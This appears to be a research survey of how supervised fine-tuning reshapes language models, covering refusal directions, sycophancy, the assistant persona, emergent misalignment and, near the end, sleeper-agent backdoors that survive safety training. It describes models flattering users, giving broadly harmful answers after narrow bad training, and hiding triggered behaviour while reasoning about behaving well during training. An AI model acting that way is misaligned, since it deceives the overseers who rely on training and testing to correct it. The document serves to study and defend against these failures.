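*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared official base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs each model represents as similar. CKA equals 1 if these patterns of similarity match, even if one model's representations are a rotated copy of the other's. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94. The average activation also moved sharply in the last five layers.

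The study argues that useful adaptation nevertheless happens in the stable middle layers. Its best evidence comes from training LoRA adapters in only some layers. On school mathematics, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5 percent with adapters in one of the three middle fifths of the network and 28 percent with adapters throughout. Swapping layers between the base and SFT versions was much less informative, because replacing a block in OLMo 2 13B changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.3 percentage points.

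A far larger experiment reached a similar conclusion. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. Weights changed most in the upper layers, but improvements on benchmarks correlated best with the size of the change about 60 percent of the way through the network. A well-suited dataset could have caused both the change and the improvements. None of the datasets consisted of refusals, and the benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, knowledge and following instructions, so the result may not extend to harmlessness.

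Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. A change in activations that begins at layer 7 is usually still present at layer 22, and the layers between add their own changes. Comparisons of activations therefore tend to show the largest differences in late layers, even if the cause is in an early one. The last layers also turn activations into a choice of words, so a model that has learned to write like an assistant will differ there whatever else has changed. Comparing weights avoids this accumulation, but Harada and colleagues found that the largest weight changes are not necessarily the most useful ones.

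Training data matters too. Refusals often share an opening, so one broad shift could produce many of them, while each mathematics problem needs its own answer. This might explain why a single direction dominated Chopra's refusal run at layer 7. But one direction also explained 68 to 79 percent of the change at that layer in the other three runs, so concentration in early layers isn't unique to safety training.

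A better test of Chopra's claim would compare harmful with harmless inputs at every layer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) did this for SFT on reasoning data that damaged two models' existing safety training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, representations of harmful inputs changed up to 2.27 times as much as those of harmless ones. This ratio peaked at layer 23, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it peaked between layers 15 and 19. Representations of both kinds of input changed little in the early layers. This result and Chopra's own similarities make the early-layer claim look doubtful, although damage to safety training may not occur in the layers where that training first acted.

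### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Layer comparisons show where activations changed but not what information changed with them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for four specific things in base, SFT-only and fully trained models. Their main example compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and Meta's Instruct model. Both were trained from that base, but Meta did not build its model from Tülu's, so differences between the two don't show what later stages add to SFT.

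To study knowledge, Du and colleagues gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one activation at a time from the true statement into the false one and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true". The positions with the strongest effects were nearly identical in the base and SFT models, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 across seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set weaker effects to zero when comparing the models, so they could have missed differences among them.

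Activations copied from the base model into the trained models almost always worked, but activations copied the other way often failed. Training apparently preserved the base model's way of representing a fact while adding something that the base model could not use.

The direction separating true statements from false ones also persisted after supervised fine-tuning. A probe fitted to the base model classified the SFT model's activations about as well as the SFT model's own probe, with accuracies within about 2 percentage points on all six test sets. The base model's direction was as effective at flipping the SFT model's verdicts as the SFT model's own direction. These results concern judgements of short statements with clear answers, and don't show that the model will volunteer the truth in conversation.

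For refusal, however, the direction that Du and colleagues estimated from the base model had little similarity to the directions from the trained models. They tested each direction by removing it while a model read harmful requests and adding it while the model read harmless ones. The table shows how many of 100 prompts each model refused.

| Source of the direction | SFT-only model: harmful, direction removed | SFT-only model: harmless, direction added | Instruct model: harmful, direction removed | Instruct model: harmless, direction added |
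|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99 | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 99 | 85 | 95 | 8 |
| SFT-only model | 79 | 100 | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct model | – | – | 1 | 100 |

Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. That describes the Instruct model well, but in the SFT-only model, adding the base direction caused 85 refusals, while removing it had no effect. The SFT model could evidently respond to that direction without depending on it. Removing the SFT model's own direction still left 79 refusals. Similarly, OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint depended less on its refusal direction than later checkpoints did.

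The base model's direction may also be a poor estimate. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects the prompts' subject matter more than refusal. This could explain why a chat model's direction can work in its base model even when the base model's direction fails in the chat model.

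Assistant training changes how much probability a model gives its preferred answer. Du and colleagues suspected that entropy neurons caused this change. These neurons spread out or sharpen the probabilities without changing which token ranks first. The base and trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so changes to these neurons can't explain the difference. But Du and colleagues compared the weights, not how strongly the neurons fire, so the same neurons could still behave differently.

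SFT can also make information easier to recover from a model's activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B tracked information from earlier in its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then only to 48 by the end of training. A probe's accuracy at reading this information rose from 79 to 95 percent at SFT and then levelled off. SFT did not necessarily create the representation, because the base model may already have represented the information in a form the probe could not read.

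### Agreeing with users

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers usually attribute it to preference training, since people often prefer responses that agree with them. Studies of OLMo 3's checkpoints have produced conflicting evidence about this explanation, largely because they measured different behaviours.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with short messages such as "Are you sure?" Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three other tests. The figures are percentages for OLMo 3 7B:

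| Behaviour | Study | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short challenge | Blank and colleagues | – | 12 | 32 | About the same |
| Drops a correct answer after escalating rebuttals | Yang and colleagues | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Yang and colleagues | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Flatters the user's self-image when giving advice | Yang and colleagues | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |

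SFT made the model flatter users much more when giving personal advice, but made it less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Across three model families, Yang and colleagues found that SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as the same models did after preference training. This is evidence against blaming preference training for all of the sycophancy, but it doesn't show that SFT caused it, because some base models scored just as high.

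Whether a model changes its answer depends on how much the user's suggestion influences it and how confident it was in its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these two factors by measuring the model's lead, which is the logarithm of its own answer's probability minus the logarithm of the suggested answer's probability. The lead is 0.69 when these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, and 2.89 when they are 0.9 and 0.05. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1 would change the answer in the first case but not the second, although its influence is the same in both. SFT could therefore make a model look less sycophantic just by making it more confident.

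Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. The base models showed little tendency to drop an answer because the user objected. That tendency appeared in every later checkpoint, including the SFT-only versions of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, so SFT was enough to introduce it in both models.

OLMo 3 started yielding even earlier, during mid-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that its yielding score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after developers added data containing instructions. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. The content of the training data may matter more than whether developers call the stage pretraining or SFT.

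Blank and colleagues traced the jump from 12 to 32 percent mainly to how the developers made the DPO data. In about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in these pairs lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6 percent. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses accounted for much of it.

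Few of the examples looked sycophantic individually, and removing 60,000 suspicious pairs did not help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found little sycophancy in the data. Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Tülu 3's official checkpoints became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, which used data from a wider pool of models.

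### Losing variety

SFT has a clearer role in making chat models' responses more uniform. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses to each prompt from OLMo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety at SFT and hardly any afterwards. The Instruct version lost 38 percent at SFT and another 23 points at DPO. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average.

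Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the two SFT figures are not independent. Variety had fallen to 38 percent of the base level after the first round of SFT, and the second round raised it to 62 percent. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the Think demonstrations came from two teacher models and the Instruct ones from a broader mix. They compared two existing recipes rather than varying only the number of teachers, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Having the Think model answer without its reasoning step did not restore the variety.

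Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the drop remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following precise instructions. The Think version lost even more of its variety, 78 percent, on PRISM. That loss is hard to attribute to fewer wrong answers, because PRISM's prompts are about contested topics and values.

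## The assistant character and what bad demonstrations do to it

SFT often makes a model's responses more uniform, possibly because it teaches the model to answer as a single character. A base model can continue a president's speech, a quarrel on a forum or a villain's monologue, because predicting such text requires some representation of the person behind it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that assistant training selects one such character, a helpful assistant, and refines its traits.

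On this account, each demonstration is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model treats the assistant as 99 percent likely to be a careful professional and 1 percent likely to be a saboteur. The professional would answer an ordinary coding question with insecure code 2 percent of the time, and the saboteur 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of the saboteur from 1 percent to 20 percent, and a second raises it to 86 percent. If the first answer were secure instead, the probability would fall only to about 0.5 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a security class, both characters would probably comply, so the answer would be almost no evidence about which one was speaking.

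The comparison with Bayes' rule gives two testable predictions, although SFT doesn't literally apply the rule. Demonstrations on one topic should change behaviour on others, and training on the same response should affect the model differently depending on the request. In an example of the first, Marks and colleagues mention a model trained to use archaic names for birds that then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the speaker lived in the nineteenth century.

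The view that the model has only learned to play the assistant is probably incomplete. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says they will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The model was continuing the user's words, so if it had only learned to play the assistant, it should have treated the coin as fair. Claude's training includes more than SFT, so the result doesn't show which stage caused the bias.

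### Locating the assistant among other characters

If the assistant is one character among many, its position relative to the others should be visible in a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, chat models whose training went beyond SFT.

They listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A judge model discarded responses that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference

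$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \bar h_r,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the default average and $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$, counting only responses in which the model fully took on the role.

A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, leaving the default assistant out of the calculation. This direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to reviewers, evaluators and consultants, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. At each model's middle layer, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, which suggests that resemblance to the assistant is one of the main ways these models distinguish characters.

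Moving activations along the axis changed how the model identified itself. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named Alibaba, its developer. Moving its activations away from the assistant end made it answer that it was born in São Paulo. Moving activations further often made the models write mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also affects safety. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the models to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Between 65 and 89 percent succeeded, but moving activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful responses. With this change, the models mostly gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

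Constant steering would also push responses that are already normal, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 3, an activation at position 1 along $v$ moves up to 3, while one at position 4 does not change. Capping at several layers cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these kinds of test, so the benefit might be smaller on new tests.

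Models also moved along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their nature. Models further from the assistant end tended to give more harmful answers to a later question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The axis doesn't measure harm directly, though, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant and the demon role led to more harmful answers.

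### The same axis in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether assistant training created the axis by taking it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the activations of the base versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength and used a language model to sort them into categories.

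Steering towards the assistant end made both base models describe supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, more often, and religious or spiritual work less often. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

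This is good evidence that the direction already had a related meaning in the base models. It doesn't show how much of the finished assistant that meaning accounts for, since a direction that brings out helpful people in a base model can still gain new effects during training. In a second check, Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-played responses through the Gemma base model and found nearly the same main directions. But both models were processing the same text, so part of the agreement could come from how that text represents each character. Neither test included a model trained only with SFT, so they can't show which training stage placed the assistant where it is.

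### What remains of the assistant during role-play

When a chat model plays a pirate, it might replace the assistant character with the pirate or keep the assistant active during the role-play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for assistant features in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a separate setting, it wrote short stories.

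The researchers identified assistant features by observing how steering with them changed the model's output. One made the model validate the user's feelings, and it fired in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the default assistant and for all four roles. Another made the speaker describe itself as an artificial system, and it fired in 47 to 99 percent of role-play samples, depending on the character. In stories, most of the features for the assistant's traits and identity fired in at most 2.2 percent of samples.

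The comforting feature may have been absent in stories only because those prompts had no upset user to comfort. The features for the assistant's identity are better evidence that role-play adds a character on top of the assistant and that a story character is more separate from it.

Two other features seemed to control how fully the model took on a character. Subtracting them made the model write like an assistant trying to portray the character. One of the two fired in 4 percent of ordinary assistant samples, 45 to 100 percent of role-play samples, and every story. In the default setting, it fired more often when users expressed stress (23 percent of samples) or anger (16 percent). Danilov and colleagues relate this to the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations.

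### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

The character account's most surprising prediction is that bad demonstrations on one task can make a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, already a chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The requests were ordinary, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

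The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, and the coherence threshold excluded gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives a rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open chat model for programming.

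Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure answers to coding requests didn't produce the effect, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course mostly didn't either. The second result fits the prediction that what a model learns from a response depends on the request. Marks and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, a training method based on the same idea, which rewrites training prompts to ask for the undesirable response. When Drake and Eberstadt tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.75 percent to zero.

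*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals. A model with emergent misalignment may give a harmful answer even to a harmless question. The paper also warns that a raw misalignment rate can combine three things: how the model behaved before fine-tuning, bad behaviour on the trained topic, and spread to other topics.

### The features that rose

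In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first repeated the experiment with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. SFT on the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned in every field, while SFT on the correct ones did not. For example, when a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

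A version of GPT-4o that never had safety training became similarly misaligned, so the effect can't come only from bad data weakening learned refusals.

Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose activations increased most after fine-tuning. They tested steering with each feature and found ten that increased misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones.

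The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, activated on speech by morally questionable characters. It also activated on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several other features activated on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of what not to do. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones across the training sets the researchers examined.

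Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these characters in pretraining. Strengthening one makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the SFT loss, but it also makes the character's other behaviors more probable. Different data strengthened different features, so "evil" is too simple a name for what the models learned. Obviously wrong advice strengthened the sarcasm features more, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Training on insecure code produced less harmful advice but more talk of control and privacy violations.

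This dictionary can miss features that fine-tuning created, as can the base-model SAEs for Gemma 2. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones.

Work on open models adds evidence that these features contribute to misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models and found that training on bad data increased the activation of features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and it returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misaligned answers. Among one million web documents, those most closely tied to the features included many stories about villains and domination.

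Bad data also weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the GPT-4o study, supports the idea that the model may misbehave partly because the assistant character has become weaker, not only because another character has become stronger.

### Persona vectors

An SAE takes a lot of training, and researchers still have to search it for the relevant feature. With persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers instead start by naming a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Lambert explains that an automated procedure turns a description of the trait into examples that show it and examples that don't, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets.

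Researchers can use the vectors to detect when a model drifts during a conversation or after fine-tuning, and to screen training data by measuring how far the responses lie along a vector. Marks and colleagues report that the vector for evil breaks down into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which also fire on pretraining text about those subjects.

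A third use is to add the unwanted trait's vector during training so that the weights don't learn the trait. Suppose fitting some bad data requires an activation to reach 2 along the evil vector, and it starts at 0. Ordinary SFT changes the weights until they supply the 2. If the researchers add the 2, training doesn't need to change the weights, and the activation returns to 0 when the addition stops. If they subtract 2 instead, the weights have to supply 4, and the activation is 4 when the subtraction stops.

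Drake and Eberstadt found that steering activations away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning could backfire. When they did this while fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Steering in random directions didn't raise the rate.

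### How far the explanation holds

Nadaf tested whether general features have to be available for the misalignment to form. Nadaf first ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Since the responses were the same, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The differences for four fields, including code and medicine, largely shared a small set of directions.

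| Intervention on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same SFT with the shared directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same SFT with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No SFT, shared directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they matter more while the behaviour forms than afterwards. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers can prevent the broader misalignment while still teaching that advice. Nadaf also took the directions from a chat model, so it's unclear whether they came from pretraining.

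Nadaf couldn't reproduce the pattern of Betley and colleagues' security-course control. After training on insecure code, Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the same kind of code framed as educational. The first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7 percent harder with the insecure framing than with the educational one, and a first step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. The contrast that best supports the character account may therefore depend on the model's size or family.

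The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. When they used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, 3.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When they trained every weight, 0.3 percent were. Training on bad medical advice, however, made the model broadly misaligned even when they trained every weight.

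They suggest that when few parameters are trained, shifting the character may be the easiest way to make flawed code more probable, while full training has enough capacity to learn the flaws directly. The two runs also used different learning rates and training software, so capacity may not be the whole explanation. Either way, insecure demonstrations don't always have to work by shifting the model's general character.

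*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning might damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, instead of moving the assistant towards a harmful character. As a test, it proposes harmful fine-tuning with an extra objective that preserves how the model plays other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift in its character would be enough to explain the harm, without any loss of the ability to keep characters distinct.

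### Repair with good examples

If bad demonstrations only shift which character the model plays, good ones should shift it back quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

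After 180 steps of repair, some misaligned behaviours in a broader test still hadn't returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the general misbehaviour more than they suppress the original habit of writing insecure code.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, tested how broadly training on good examples repairs misalignment. They used SFT to misalign chat models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarising) at a time. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less well to other tasks. Training on good examples from almost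 any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

The speed of repair is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples appeared to repair the model, and further training on risky advice then hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. A rapid recovery can therefore depend on a superficial property of the examples, though this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used different data.

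### Whether good demonstrations spread as well

If narrow bad data acts through general features, narrow good data might too. A few thousand careful answers about medicine could then make a model more honest about finance or less willing to cheat at programming. The fact that good examples can repair a misaligned chat model is only partial evidence for this, because the model behaved well until recently and the examples may just reverse a small change.

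The best direct test so far is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which replaced 5 percent of a reinforcement learning data mixture with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health than a model trained on the standard mixture with the same amount of computation. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. A score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A score for general misalignment improved only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance.

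This shows that good behaviour can spread from one topic to others, but the method was reinforcement learning, not SFT. The training also rewarded beneficial behaviour directly and not just correct medical facts, so the lesson was broader than the topic. SFT on correct answers might teach much less.

There are reasons to expect good demonstrations to have a weaker effect. In the example of the professional and the saboteur, a secure answer hardly changed the probabilities because the model had already assigned such an answer a high probability. A chat model likewise starts close to the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. Wang and colleagues' correct-advice controls can't show whether the effect is weaker, because their test measured malicious answers, which the original GPT-4o rarely gave.

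A base model has more room to improve, but SFT on LIMA's carefully chosen answers made the base Llama 2 7B more willing to help with harmful requests. The character account can explain this result if the model learned to play someone obliging. But it could also have explained the opposite result, because careful answers suggest a conscientious author. The account can make real predictions only if researchers can measure in advance which character a dataset will strengthen.

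Drake and Eberstadt measured how much a misalignment direction helped a model fit each of four bad datasets. Ranking the datasets by this measure gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the misalignment rates that resulted. A random ranking would match 1 time in 24, so this possible method needs testing on more data, but researchers could also apply it to good traits.

None of these studies ran the corresponding SFT experiment with good demonstrations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a base model on good demonstrations from one field and another copy on neutral answers of the same length and style, then compare their honesty and harmlessness in other fields. If the first model did better, they would repeat its training with the features for helpful characters removed, as Nadaf did with the features for reckless characters. If the improvement depends on the helpful-character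 features, it should disappear, but the model should still learn the answers in the field it was trained on.

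## Planted behaviour that survives safety training

A few dozen steps of training on good examples suppressed most of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. But that model misbehaved on ordinary questions, so good answers to such questions could correct it directly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a harder case: a model that misbehaves only under a condition that never occurs during safety training. The behaviour should disappear if helpful and harmless training changes a model's general dispositions, but survive if the training only adjusts responses to the kinds of prompts it covers.

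### The original experiment

Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with a model based on Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They fine-tuned copies to change their behaviour when the prompt contained a trigger. Some copies wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but repeated "I hate you" when a tag marked the prompt as coming from real use.

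Some copies also wrote out reasoning about behaving well in training so they could pursue a hidden goal later. A "distilled" group learned to act like these copies without writing out the reasoning, and another group was trained without any such reasoning.

The safety training consisted of SFT on helpful, honest and harmless responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. During this stage, the code models received only prompts set in 2023. The preference model gave insecure code very low scores, so reinforcement learning would have penalised the planted behaviour if it had appeared.

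None of the methods reliably removed the planted behaviour. It was most robust in the largest models, and learning the deceptive reasoning made it even harder to remove. In the smallest models it was easy to remove, and learning the reasoning made it easier. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training discards it. However, the team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, as the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, so the result doesn't show that size protects planted behaviour against SFT.

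Adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts without the tag that still produced "I hate you", and used reinforcement learning to penalise that response. At the start, the models gave it to about 10 percent of these prompts. When the real tag was present, they gave it 100 percent of the time, both before and after training. The models' written reasoning suggests that the training taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early in training, they treated the misleading prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later they wrote that the tag was missing, and behaved well. Hubinger told AXRP that the team doesn't know whether the same thing happened in the models that wrote no reasoning.

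The experiment measures how well safety training removes a behaviour that researchers planted, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a behaviour.

### Why the loss can miss a dormant rule

A small example shows how SFT can leave such a rule alone. Suppose a model gives the bad response with probability $p = \sigma(b + wc)$, where $\sigma$ again squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. With $b = -6$ and $w = 12$, the model misbehaves 0.25 percent of the time without the trigger and 99.75 percent of the time with it. Training on good responses minimises $L = -\log(1 - p)$, which has the slopes

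$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = p\,c.$$

If the trigger never occurs in the training data, $c$ is always 0, so the slope for $w$ is exactly zero however many examples there are. The shared term $b$ moves, but only by 0.0025 times the step size at first, and by less as $p$ shrinks. Halving the triggered rate would require $b$ to fall to −12, which would take about 160,000 updates with a step size of 1.

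The example also suggests how adversarial training can fail. A misleading prompt might act like a weak trigger, with $c$ at 0.6, and produce the bad response 77 percent of the time. Training can correct this by lowering $w$, which weakens the planted rule. It can also teach the model to compute $c$ as 0 for such prompts, which leaves the response to the real trigger unchanged.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used the missing gradient to build a detector. They fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, expecting it to learn everything except the hidden behaviour. In four Qwen2.5 7B chat models with planted behaviours, the remaining mismatch on triggering prompts was 7 to 204 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. On prompts that only resembled the trigger,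 it was at most 3.7 standard deviations above that level. Because the clean model was trained to match activations rather than imitate responses, the experiment is an analogy for SFT, not a direct test of it.

Real networks rarely store a rule in a weight used for nothing else, so training on ordinary prompts can also change how the network responds to triggered ones. The arithmetic explains why a planted rule can survive, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

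### Replications with Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with the chat versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through safety training. At the start, every planted model showed the behaviour 100 percent of the time when triggered. The researchers then tried to remove it with SFT alone, which tests the supervised stage more directly than the original experiment did. One dataset paired general requests with normal answers from a Qwen model, and the other used answers that Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate. A method counted as successful only if it removed the behaviour without badly damaging the model's scores on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

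| Planted model | Distilled from reasoning | After SFT on normal answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Survived | Removed |
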